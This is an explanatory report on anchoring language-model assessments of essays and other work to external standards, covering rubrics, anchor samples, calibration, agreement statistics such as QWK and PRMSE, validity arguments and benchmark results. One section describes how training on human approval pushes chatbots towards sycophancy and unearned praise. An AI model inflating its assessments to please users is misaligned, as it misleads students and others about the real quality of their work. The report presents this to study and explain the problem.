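# Anchoring AI assessments of user work to external quality standards

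## What it means to tie a judgement to an outside standard

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to assess work such as school essays, computer code, research papers and grant proposals. The model answers with a score, a verdict or comments, and it will usually give a score even if it isn't based on any standard. Teachers, examiners and journal editors have long made similar assessments, and specialists in educational measurement developed methods for making a score mean the same thing whoever gives it. Much of that work involves tying the score to an external standard, a basis for judging work that does not depend on what the person asking wants or on the assessor's habits. Researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

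Suppose a student asks a chatbot to rate an essay from 1 to 5. The model might reply that the essay meets level 4 of the course's marking guide, that most trained readers would give it a 4, or that essays like it usually pass. These are different claims, though they probably all sound like the same good news to the student. Checking the first requires the marking guide, the second a panel of trained readers, and the third a record of what happened to earlier essays. A model can make any of these claims without having the guide, the panel or the record, so the wording of a claim is no evidence that it is true.

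### A text, a panel, a record

The marking guide is a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a manual from the American organisation behind the GRE admission test, includes a sample with five levels. An essay at level 4 "presents a generally well-developed response that somewhat conveys meaning", while one at level 3 has obvious flaws but still shows competence. This rubric is holistic, which means the rater (the person or model assigning the score) makes one judgement of the whole piece. With an analytic rubric, the rater scores each criterion separately, such as argument, evidence and grammar, and the rater or the testing programme may then add up the scores. Analytic scores show students which criteria earned or lost them points. However, the rater has to separate qualities that overlap, since an essay whose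 ideas do not connect will look weak on both organisation and argument.

Words like "generally" and "somewhat" don't specify an exact degree, so a teacher of twelve-year-olds and a university examiner could both adopt the ETS wording and draw the line between 3 and 4 in very different places. An industrial standard for safety glasses can be more exact, specifying a steel ball 6 millimetres across and the speed at which it must strike the lens. Some rubrics come closer to that precision. Another ETS sample, for a social studies question, gives two points for two accurate pieces of evidence, one point for one and nothing for none, so the rater only has to decide what counts as accurate. For essays, judging the claim "it meets level 4" requires both the text and a shared way of reading it. Testing programmes supply this with exemplars, which are real responses that several experts have read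 and given an agreed score.

"Most trained readers would give it a 4" is a claim about how people would score an essay. To support it, someone has to define who counts as a trained reader, have enough of them score the essay independently, and keep every score. The spread matters as well as the average. Suppose seven of ten readers give the essay a 4, two give it a 3 and one gives it a 5, while in another group of ten, five give it a 3 and five give it a 5. The averages are 3.9 and 4.0, which both round to 4, but nobody in the second group gave the essay a 4. The spread of scores that qualified reviewers would give the same work is called the expert distribution. It is useful to a student whose essay will go to a single examiner, because that examiner may not give the average score.

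The third reply is a prediction, so it requires a record of past essays and their results, along with decisions about what "like this" covers, which result counts and how often "usually" means. Lumen Learning, which hosts open course materials, gives a hypothetical example from graduate admissions in which 95% of students who score 600 or above on the verbal part of the GRE go on to pass all their required courses. That record shows what a score of 600 predicts, which a description of good verbal reasoning could not show. A student with 600 may still not get in, because a department may have more such applicants than places and will then take the top few. Outcomes depend on competition, money and who decides that year, as well as on the work.

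The standards can therefore give different results for the same essay without anyone making a mistake. The essay could fit the level 4 description, divide experienced readers because its thesis is unorthodox, and fail because this year's examiner cares most about the set texts. The right standard depends on what the student wants to know. In measurement theory, validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, so a score can be sound for one of these purposes and useless for another.

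### How a language model comes to produce a number

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a number. At each step it computes a value for every token in its vocabulary and converts these values into probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, explain that when the model gives a score, it assigns a probability to each number it could print next. The system normally shows either the most likely number or one it draws at random using these probabilities.

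Suppose the model assigns our student's essay a 30% probability of a 3, 45% of a 4 and 25% of a 5. If the system always picks the most likely score, the student sees a 4. If it draws at random from these probabilities, the student sees a different score more than half the time, and two separate requests return different scores about 64% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of a 4 rises from 45% to about 57%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

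Even then, the single number leaves out a lot of information. Suppose the model gives a second essay a 10% chance of a 2, 35% of a 3, 50% of a 4 and 5% of a 5. Its most likely score is also 4, but its probability-weighted average is 3.5, compared with 3.95 for the first essay. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes that picking the most likely value maps different distributions onto the same score and discards their shape. The average keeps some of that information, but a person using an ordinary chat window never sees it.

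Many models write out their reasoning before giving a score, and the score depends on that reasoning because the model predicts each token from all the text before it. If the reasoning happens to begin with the essay's weak conclusion, a 3 becomes more likely. As the model follows one line of reasoning, the spread over scores narrows, an effect Wang and colleagues call sharpening. A second run could follow a different line, so a narrow spread doesn't mean the score is certain.

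The wording of the request affects the score in the same way. When a user changes the scale from 5 points to 100, the model predicts a new number from the new prompt rather than converting 4/5 to 80/100, and people who write "80/100" may not use it the way they use "4/5". In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) hold the work, the criteria and the model fixed and vary only the number range. They call the design of the range "numerical scoring topology", which covers its width, how finely it divides, where it starts, whether it is symmetrical and where its limits fall. They argue that evaluators should treat the range as part of the measuring instrument.

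A new version of the model changes more than any prompt does, because the company has altered the internal values that produce the probabilities. This can happen even when the product's name and the student's question stay the same. For that reason, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, treats a version update as a change of measuring instrument.

A model's score of 4 probably reflects a blend of the marking habits in its training text, which contains rubrics, marked essays and reviews, so the score isn't arbitrary. But nobody chose that blend or can look it up. Putting a rubric into the prompt helps to the extent that it makes fitting scores more probable, but the model still has to interpret words like "somewhat", and it still produces the score as likely text.

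Training on human approval can also bias a chatbot towards agreeable answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this process encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. When the further training is light, agreeable answers become more common if, among the answers the model already gives, they earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. The proof concerns agreement with false beliefs, but the same reasoning should apply to unearned praise wherever people prefer the kinder of two assessments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed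 with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that whether users like an answer is one of the company's training signals, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

### Verdicts, comments, rankings and repeats

Judging a piece of work is easy to confuse with encouraging its author, partly because kindness has a proper place in feedback. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* distinguishes formative assessment, which gives feedback during learning so that teachers and students can adjust, from summative assessment at the end of a unit or course. A tutor giving formative feedback may reasonably start with an essay's best paragraph and leave the comma splices for next week. But if the wish to encourage changes the score, the student may hand in a draft that needed another week. The tutor can encourage the student without changing the score by saying, "This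 is a 3, and a clearer second section would probably make it a 4." OpenAI's guidelines for its models similarly ask for honest feedback and warn against "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*.

That reply also combines a score with a critique, and people tend to treat the quality of one as evidence for the other. A reader can check each strength or fault in the critique against the essay, such as whether the second section lacks evidence, but checking the score also requires the scale. A detailed, accurate critique makes the score look careful, but a model can list an essay's real defects and still give it the same 4 it gives every essay. The reverse also happens, when a model gives a reasonable score but criticizes faults the essay does not have.

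An essay's rank does not show its absolute level. If a teacher asks a model to put thirty essays in order, the best essay comes first even if all thirty are poor. "Level 4" is what NCME terms a criterion-referenced interpretation, which compares performance with a defined body of skill or a cut-off. "Top tenth of the class" is a norm-referenced interpretation, which compares performance with how a reference group did. A rater who gives every essay one point less than the panel does gets the ranking right but the level wrong. Measurement specialists call this consistently low scoring severity, and its opposite leniency.

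Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write down a small model of scoring that shows why the difference matters when a new version arrives. They express the score of a piece of work as

s = g(w · z + b)

Here z is a list of the model's assessments on separate criteria, w holds the weight of each criterion, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a number on the scale. If only b changes, all the essays' scores rise or fall together and their order stays the same. A change in w can reverse the order. Suppose one essay earns 5 for argument and 2 for style, and another earns 3 and 5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first essay wins, 4.1 to 3.6. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it loses, 3.2 to 4.2. If g becomes nearly flat, essays of different quality all receive about the same score, as when a model gives everything a 4. Nobody can observe z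 or w directly, so the formula is a way to sort failures by their symptoms and does not describe how a model works internally.

Consistency is the easiest property for users to test, because they can ask again and see whether the score changes. NCME calls agreement among repeated scores from one rater intra-rater reliability. It does not measure whether the scores are right. A bathroom scale can read three kilograms heavy every morning. Similarly, setting a model's temperature to zero removes most of the variation between runs without bringing the score any closer to a panel's. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has each model score each response three times under one rubric, and measures agreement among the repeats separately from agreement with human ratings.

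### Anchor samples and calibration

Checking whether a rater's 4 means the same as the panel's 4 requires giving the rater work that the panel has already scored. A set of such work is called an anchor sample. Schools and testing companies have long used "anchor papers", which HMH's *Glossary of Testing, Measurement* describes as student responses that exemplify each possible score point and guide raters in training. The sample needs to cover the whole scale, because good essays alone cannot show how a rater scores bad ones.

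Calibration means fitting a rater's scores to an external scale, using work already scored on that scale. The word has other meanings in testing, including one that concerns linking the scores of two different tests. For human raters, calibration mostly involves practice and a check. An ETS manual describes qualifying tests in which raters score responses that already have agreed scores. Raters who miss the required accuracy may get more training and another attempt, or may have to leave the session. The programme then mixes more pre-scored responses into the ordinary workload, about one in twenty in one of the manual's case studies. These checks are meant to catch drift, a gradual change in raters' standards that the raters themselves don't notice. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes calibration as a form of quality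 control against drift.

The person running a language model can put anchor essays and their scores into the prompt as examples, or leave the prompt alone and correct the model's scores afterwards. If the model scores the anchor essays 0.8 points above the panel on average, and by about the same amount at every level, subtracting 0.8 is a reasonable correction. In Zhang and Yang's formula, this corrects for a change in b. Subtraction cannot restore an order that a change in w has reversed, because two essays with the same old score may now deserve different new ones, nor can it fix a model that gives every essay a 4. Zhang and Yang recommend rescoring the work when w has changed and withholding the model when it gives every essay the same score. Evaluators need the anchor essays to tell these cases apart, so the essays are worth keeping and scoring again whenever the model changes.

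An anchor sample conveys only the standard used to score it. If a panel of schoolteachers scored the anchor essays, those essays will move a model towards the teachers' scale, including any shared tendency to mark harshly, but will be little help in judging grant proposals. They also will not show whether essays that score a 4 usually pass, unless someone has recorded which ones did.

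## Measurement theory: what agreement between raters shows

After a panel has scored a set of anchor essays, someone has to decide whether a model's scores are close enough to the panel's. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent raters give the same work the same score. Several coefficients measure it, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Suppose the panel scored five essays 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 6. Model A gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it is one point too severe on every essay. Model B gives them 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, which shows score compression, the use of too narrow a part of the scale. It matches the panel on the middle three essays but scores the weakest too high and the strongest too low.

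### Counting agreement

Exact agreement is the share of works on which both raters give the same score. Model A gets 0% and Model B gets 60%. The measure ignores how far apart the scores are, so giving a 5 to an essay that deserves a 6 counts as badly as giving it a 1. Lucky matches also count. As *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) points out, a rater who gives every essay the most common score can reach 60% or more without reading any of them. Matches are easier on short scales. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing programmes aim for 85% exact agreement on two-point scales but only 60% on six-point ones.

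Cohen's kappa removes the credit for luck:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the observed share of matches. C is the share expected by chance if each rater gave the same number of 3s, 4s and so on, but assigned them to essays at random. For Model B, C is 0.20, so kappa is 0.40/0.80, or 0.50. A rater who gives every essay a 4 gets a kappa of zero. Model A's kappa is −0.19, which is worse than chance, even though its scores are never more than a point off. This happens because kappa gives every miss the same weight, whatever its size.

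Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the usual coefficient in essay scoring, and it penalises large gaps more than small ones. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) writes out the weights:

QWK = 1 − Σ w(i,j) O(i,j) / Σ w(i,j) E(i,j), where w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

O(i,j) is the number of works that got score i from one rater and j from the other, E(i,j) is the number expected by chance, and N is the number of points on the scale. On a six-point scale, a one-point gap has a weight of 1/25, or 0.04, and a five-point gap has a weight of 1. Model A's five one-point gaps add up to 0.20. If we pair the panel's scores with Model A's at random, the expected total is 1.00, so QWK is 1 − 0.20/1.00, or 0.80. Model B's two one-point gaps add up to 0.08, and its expected total is 0.56, so its QWK is about 0.86.

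Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Model A's correlation with the panel is exactly 1, and Model B's is about 0.95. Adding a constant to every score or compressing the scale doesn't change the correlation, so a model that scored the five essays 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 would also have a correlation of 1.

The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the works. The consistency version excludes constant differences between raters, while the absolute-agreement version counts them as error. Model A gets 1.00 for consistency and 0.83 for absolute agreement, and Model B gets 0.86 and 0.88. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a consistency value well above the absolute one indicates a systematic difference between raters.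 Comparing the two values reveals Model A's offset but not Model B's compression.

| Coefficient | Model A | Model B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 60% | Chance, and the size of a miss |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | 0.50 | The size of a miss |
| QWK | 0.80 | 0.86 | Whether misses come from severity, compression or wrong order |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.95 | The level and width of the scale |
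| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.86 | Constant differences in level |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.83 | 0.88 | The cause of a miss |

Model A's average is one point below the panel's, and adding a point to each of its scores reproduces the panel's scores exactly. Model B's average already equals the panel's, so adding or subtracting any constant would make its scores less accurate. Moving each of Model B's scores 50% further from their average gives 2.5, 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 5.5, which halves the squared error. However, no correction can separate the two weakest essays, because Model B gave them the same score.

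Choosing the model with the higher QWK therefore means choosing the one that is harder to correct. Whether that's a mistake depends on the use. If there are no anchor essays to reveal the offset, Model B is probably better for a student who wants to know her level. For picking the best of five essays, Model A is perfect as it stands. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology study, makes the same distinction: consistency is enough for choosing the highest and lowest of a set, but comparing scores with a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement.

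QWK becomes more informative when researchers report its parts. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses a close approximation:

QWK ≈ r × 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

r is the correlation, the σs are the two raters' standard deviations and the μs are their averages. The fraction equals 1 when the two raters have the same average and spread, and is smaller otherwise. For Model A the product is 1.00 × 0.80, so all of the loss comes from the fraction. For Model B it is about 0.95 × 0.90. Readers can tell which kind of model a paper tested if it reports the correlation, averages and standard deviations alongside QWK.

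### The ceiling that noisy experts impose

So far this report has treated the panel's scores as correct, but experts make errors too. Classical test theory, the oldest framework for handling these errors, treats each observed score as a true score plus an error. The "true" score is the average the work would get from all qualified raters, so it is a consensus and can still be wrong about the work's quality.

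Reliability is the share of variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* distinguishes reliability, which is how well a health or educational test tells works apart, from agreement, which is whether the scores are identical. If one rater's scores have a variance of 100, with 64 from true differences between essays and 36 from error, the reliability is 0.64. The scores of two such raters will correlate at 0.64 if their errors are independent.

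Now suppose a perfect model gives every essay its true score. Its standard deviation is 8 and the rater's is 10. The two sets of scores share a variance of 64, so they correlate at 64/(8 × 10), or 0.80. That is the square root of the reliability, and it is the most that any model can achieve without predicting the rater's errors:

highest possible correlation = √reliability

A correlation of 0.75 with this rater would therefore be close to the 0.80 that a perfect model would get. The perfect model also agrees with the rater better than a second rater does, 0.80 against 0.64, because its scores contain no error and the second rater's do. Researchers can estimate a model's correlation with the true scores by dividing its correlation with one rater by the square root of the correlation between raters. For a model that correlates 0.60 with this rater, the estimate would be 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

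Hiring more raters raises the ceiling, because their errors partly cancel. Averaging k raters divides the error variance by k, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the reliability of one rater. If ρ is 0.50, four raters together reach 2/2.5, or 0.80, and it takes nine to reach 0.90. The ceiling on correlation rises from 0.71 with one rater to 0.89 with four and 0.95 with nine. A model's reported agreement can therefore go up between two studies simply because the second one paid for more raters.

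ELLIPSE, a public collection of essays by English learners, gives very similar numbers. Two raters from a pool of 26 scored each essay, and Uto finds that their average QWK with each other is 0.50. He estimates that, against the average of the two raters, a perfect model would reach 0.82 and a model with as much error as one human would reach 0.58. A specialised scoring system had a reported QWK of 0.69, although on a different split of the essays. The fair comparison for replacing a single rater is 0.58, because the 0.50 compares two noisy scores with each other, while the system had the easier job of matching an average. The system's score is still higher than 0.58, though by a smaller margin than over 0.50, and it is well below 0.82.

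On ASAP, a collection of American school essays with more consistent raters, the corresponding averages are 0.75 for two humans, 0.81 for a model as noisy as one human and 0.93 for a perfect model. The same calculation gives much lower figures for grant proposals, whose reviewers often disagree far more.

These ceilings depend on the assumption that raters err independently. If every rater overrates work that uses long words, averaging their scores preserves the error, and the formula treats it as part of the true score. Uto warns that the real ceiling for an ideal model may then be lower than the estimate. A model trained on those raters' scores could also learn to overrate work that uses long words, which would raise its measured agreement with them.

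### Dividing the variation among its sources

Classical test theory puts everything other than the true score into one error term. Generalizability theory splits that term up by estimating how much of the variance in scores comes from the work, the rater, the task, the occasion and their combinations. For example, one rater may dislike an essay that others admire, a student may write well about history and badly about science, and the same rater may score differently next week. To estimate these components separately, researchers need a design that varies their sources separately, ideally with every rater scoring every work more than once.

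The components show where more effort would help. Suppose a school wants to know how well students write in general, and each student gets one score for one essay. Of a total variance of 100, 50 comes from the students' general ability, 30 from how each student happens to suit a particular essay question, and 20 from the rater and everything else. A single score has a reliability of 50/100, or 0.50. If ten raters read the same essay, only the 20 shrinks, to 2, and the reliability rises to 50/82, or 0.61. If the ten readings are instead spread over five essays per student, with a different pair of raters for each essay, the 30 also shrinks, to 6, and the reliability rises to 50/58, or 0.86.

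*LLM Judges as Raters* used this method on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Twelve language models scored every essay three times. Differences between essays on the same question accounted for 56.7% of the variance. Differences in the models' overall severity accounted for 16.7%, their disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%, and variation between repeated scores from the same model for 7.8%. Small components involving the essay questions made up the rest.

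Asking the same model again reduces only the 7.8%. Excluding differences between questions, about 59% of the variance in a single score from a randomly chosen model comes from the essay. On these figures, averaging ten scores from that model would raise this share only to about 63%. Averaging one score from each of ten different models would raise it to about 93%, because their differences in severity and taste would partly cancel too. Even so, the average would approach the standard the models share, which could be quite different from the human one.

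### Estimating severity separately from quality

When different raters score different essays, a low average could mean severe raters or weak work. If one student gets a 3 from Rater 1 and another gets a 4 from Rater 2, nobody can tell from those scores whether the second essay is better. But if both raters also score ten of the same essays, and Rater 1 averages a point lower on those, the two students' essays are probably about equal.

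The many-facet Rasch model extends this reasoning to large numbers of raters, works and tasks at once. For two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, it says:

log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = quality − severity − difficulty − step k

Each piece of work has a quality, each rater a severity, and each task or criterion a difficulty. The step is how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k on this scale. All four are measured in logits. Suppose an essay's quality minus the difficulty and the step is 1. A rater of severity 0 is then about 2.7 times as likely to give it k as k − 1, so it gets k in 73% of the cases where it gets one of those two scores. With a rater of severity 2, that figure falls to 27%. Software finds the values that best fit all the scores together, so the quality estimates are already adjusted for each rater's severity.

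The estimates depend on how well the raters are linked. If two groups of raters score none of the same essays, and nothing else connects them, the statistical model can't place both groups on one severity scale. The scale also needs a zero point. *LLM Judges as Raters* uses the pooled human score, so "severe" means severe compared with those humans. If all the raters were language models, "severe" would only mean severe compared with other language models, and there would be no external standard.

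The basic version also gives each rater one severity for the whole scale. That describes Model A but not Model B, which is lenient towards weak essays and severe towards strong ones. Analysts look for such raters in the residuals, the differences between the actual scores and those the Rasch model predicts. This problem arises in practice with language models, whose severity differs widely from model to model and, on some exams, also varies with the quality of the essay.

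### The accepted tests for automated scoring

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), a paper from ETS, set numerical thresholds that the field still widely uses. They are meant for high-stakes exams in which machine scores supplement human ones. The machine's QWK or correlation with human scores should be at least 0.70 and less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. The machine's average score should differ from the human average by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

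*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains that the 0.70 threshold corresponds to about half the variance in scores, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. This reasoning works for a correlation but less well for QWK, which also depends on averages and spreads. The limit on the drop from human agreement makes the test stricter where humans agree closely. If two raters reach 0.85, a machine at 0.72 passes the 0.70 threshold but falls too far below the human agreement. The comparison is fair only if the machine's scores, like the second human's, are compared with those of a single rater. Comparing them with an average of two raters gives the machine an advantage, for the reason the ELLIPSE figures show.

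Model A passes the QWK test but fails the test of averages badly, because its average score is about 0.7 standard deviations too low. Model B has a QWK of 0.86 and no difference in averages, so it passes both tests, and it also passes the third unless the human raters agree with each other almost perfectly. The tests would thus reject Model A, even though adding the same number to every score would fix it, and accept Model B, which no correction can fully fix. Comparing the standard deviations, or looking at the average error at each score level, would reveal Model B's problem.

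Besides proposing the thresholds, Williamson and colleagues asked whether the system measures what the exam is meant to measure, whether its scores relate to independent measures as human scores do, whether they generalise across tasks, and how using the system affects test takers and particular groups of them. Later work often applied only the thresholds. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) criticise reporting QWK alone and test eight kinds of model on about 27,000 French exam essays using a broader set of measures. They could not compare the models' scores with independent measures because they had no other scores for the same people.

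### What is wrong with QWK

Researchers often describe QWK values in words. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adopts the convention that 0.80 or more is "almost perfect agreement". Model A meets that standard, although it gave no essay the same score as the panel.

QWK also depends on which works are in the sample. Suppose a model's scores have the same mean and variance as the human raters' scores, and its squared error averages 0.4. In a mixed class where the scores have a variance of 2, its QWK is 0.90. In a selective class where the variance is 0.4, the same error gives a QWK of 0.50. Adding a few very weak and a few very strong essays to a test set will usually raise QWK without any change in the model. QWK values from different exams are therefore weak evidence about which model is better.

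Critics of kappa also point to the "kappa paradox", in which agreement is high but kappa is low. Suppose two raters mark the same 100 essays pass or fail, and each fails five, never the same one. They agree on 90 essays, but kappa is about −0.05. QWK is the same, because every disagreement on a two-point scale has the same weight. The low value seems right here, because the raters never agree that an essay should fail.

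The squared penalty is harder to defend because it comes from the formula rather than the rubric. It makes a two-point miss four times as bad as a one-point miss everywhere on the scale. If 4 is the pass mark, a student whose 4 is scored as a 3 fails the exam, but scoring a 6 as a 4 may do no harm because the student still passes.

QWK also compares only two sets of scores at a time, so researchers with ten experts have to average their scores or compare them pair by pair. Averaging hides how the experts' scores varied, so a model can get full credit for a 4 that none of the experts gave. Tian and colleagues repeat earlier critics' sensible recommendation to look at the full table of human scores against machine scores before relying on any summary of it.

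One alternative deals with the noise in human scores directly. The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) compares a model's errors with those of a lazy rater who gives every work the average:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting true scores) / (variance of true scores)

Rater error does not lower its maximum of 1, but estimating it requires some works with at least two human scores. If we treat our panel's scores as true, Model A gets 0.50 and Model B gets 0.80. The formula divides into parts that are more useful than the total. Model A loses 0.50, all because of the offset. Model B loses 0.10 because it ranks the works imperfectly and 0.10 because its scores are bunched together.

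PRMSE and QWK can disagree sharply. Casabianca and colleagues report a test question on which automated scores had a QWK of 0.86 and almost the same average as human scores, yet a PRMSE of 0.25. QWK is highest when the model's scores spread as widely as the human ones, whereas squared error is lowest when an imperfect model's scores stay closer to the average. If the model's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the true scores, squared error is lowest when they have only 80% of the true scores' spread. A model trained to minimise squared error can therefore be expected to compress its scores somewhat.

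### From a score to a decision

All of these coefficients compare scores with other scores, but validity also depends on how people interpret and use the scores. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned that idea into a procedure in which the people who want to use a score write down every claim that leads from the work to the decision, then check each claim with suitable evidence. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, label the steps from work to decision as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

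Suppose a college wants a language model to score a thirty-minute essay from every new student. Students who score below a 4 will have to take a remedial writing course.

**Scoring.** The college first has to show that work scored 4 fits the rubric's description of a 4. Agreement with trained raters is good evidence for this, but a model's scores can match theirs without measuring what the rubric describes. Project Essay Grade, a computer program from 1966, used measurable stand-ins for the qualities of good writing and reached correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 with human raters, enough to meet the 0.70 standard. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) altered as much as a quarter of a response and found that the scoring systems of the time still gave high scores. If long essays in a sample also tend to be good ones, even a word count will correlate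 with the experts' scores to some extent, until students learn that length raises their scores and pad their essays.

Language models make this step harder to check. In older systems, engineers chose features such as grammar errors and could document how each one related to the rubric. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues observe in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) that prompting a language model provides no such link, and that a model not trained on human ratings has no explicit connection to them either. They ask for more evidence than before, including a record of how developers chose the model and the prompt, and continued comparison with human scores. Xiong, Tang and colleagues add in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) that developers should look for ways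 the claim could fail, for instance because rewording the prompt changes the scores or the model works worse for some groups of students.

**Generalisation.** The student should get about the same score from another qualified rater, on another essay question and on another day. Cook and Hatala place inter-rater reliability under generalisation, but it covers only differences between raters. Ten raters can agree about one essay even if the student would have scored much higher on a different question. The college therefore needs several essays from at least some students, and an analysis of how much of the variance in scores comes from raters, questions and days.

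**Extrapolation.** The college also wants to use the score to predict how the student will write in her courses, where she will have sources, weeks to work and a chance to revise. Agreement between raters doesn't support this step, because two raters, or a rater and a model, can agree perfectly about thirty-minute essays that have little to do with term papers. To test the prediction, the college would have to compare the scores with students' later coursework, or with other good measures of their writing.

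**Implications.** Even an accurate prediction of coursework would not show that the remedial course helps. Cook and Hatala compare this with the prostate-specific antigen test, a blood test highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. When they wrote, doctors no longer widely recommended it for screening, because it often gave false alarms, led to unnecessary biopsies and found cancers whose treatment often did not improve the outcome. It remained useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

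*Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, a study of a checklist for setting up surgical robots, found a similar split. Agreement between independent raters supported generalisation, and there was partial evidence that the scores reflected real practice. The researchers concluded that the checklist was suitable for trainee feedback, but that the evidence did not yet justify using it for accreditation. The college could compare students who scored just below 4 with those who scored just above it, to see whether the ones who took its writing course went on to write better.

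## Essays: AI scores compared with trained raters

Computer programs scored essays for decades before chatbots existed. Project Essay Grade was followed by e-rater, which scored essays on the GMAT business-school admission test, and then by neural networks trained on thousands of human-scored essays. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) reports that these networks reach a QWK of 0.78 to 0.80 on ASAP 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, compared with 0.745 between two human raters.

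A general-purpose language model needs no such training. The user pastes in an essay, perhaps with a rubric, and asks for a score, which researchers call zero-shot scoring. Its agreement with human raters is usually lower than that of the specialised systems, and much harder to predict. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and found QWK values from 0.00 (no better than chance) to 0.97 (nearly perfect). Values varied widely within single studies as well as between them. This is partly because the studies differ in many ways. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs* (Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and found that their datasets were not comparable, with different essay questions and different arrangements of human raters, so an average across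 such studies would not describe any particular exam.

### Agreement on a single exam

Rangel and Davalos removed many of these differences by giving 22 models the same ASAP 2.0 essays, with the same rubric and prompt. Each model returned a score from 1 to 6 and a one-sentence reason. Eighteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and each scored 1,000 essays. None of the 18 reached a QWK of 0.70, the usual threshold for operational scoring. The highest QWK was 0.604, from GLM-5.2, the median was 0.481 and the lowest was 0.268.

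The models came within one point of the human score on 82% to 95% of the essays, but matched it exactly on only 36% to 49%. Because 85% of the essays had a human score of 2, 3 or 4, a rater who gave every essay a 3 without reading it would come within one point about as often as the weaker models.

Larger models were not reliably better. Gemma-4-31B, which has 31 billion parameters (the internal values set during training), reached 0.578, and the difference between it and GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion, was within sampling error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better than another DeepSeek model less than a fifth its size.

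The other four models, from the American company Anthropic, scored only the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about the same as the agreement between two human raters. However, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85. Results can shift a lot in a sample this small. MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.3 both scored 0.50 on the full sample, but 0.61 and 0.38 respectively on these 50 essays. The human figure also comes from the full collection, and two humans might agree more or less closely on these 50. The strongest models plausibly now match a human rater on this exam. Scoring all 1,000 essays would narrow the interval to roughly 0.04 on either side. *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), which compares ten older models with expert raters, also warns against ranking models on its small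 sample.

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found much weaker agreement when they tested six models from the GPT and Llama families, the newest of which were GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout. On two sets of essays from the original ASAP collection, the QWK between two human raters was 0.72, and no model exceeded 0.30 with either rater. Correlations were higher. Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.57 with one of the raters on a set where its QWK was 0.30. The gap between these two figures comes from differences in average and spread between the model's scores and the rater's, so the model was better at ordering the essays than at scoring them on the raters' scale.

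### Scores that bunch in the middle

All 18 open-weight models in the ASAP 2.0 comparison compressed the scale, spreading their scores less widely than the human raters did. Of the models' scores, 97% were 2, 3 or 4, and a typical model's scores had 62% of the spread of the human scores. The models gave essays that humans scored 6 an average of 4.00, and essays that humans scored 1 an average of 2.15. Kimi-K2.6 also compressed the scale, although its average score was only 0.01 below the human average.

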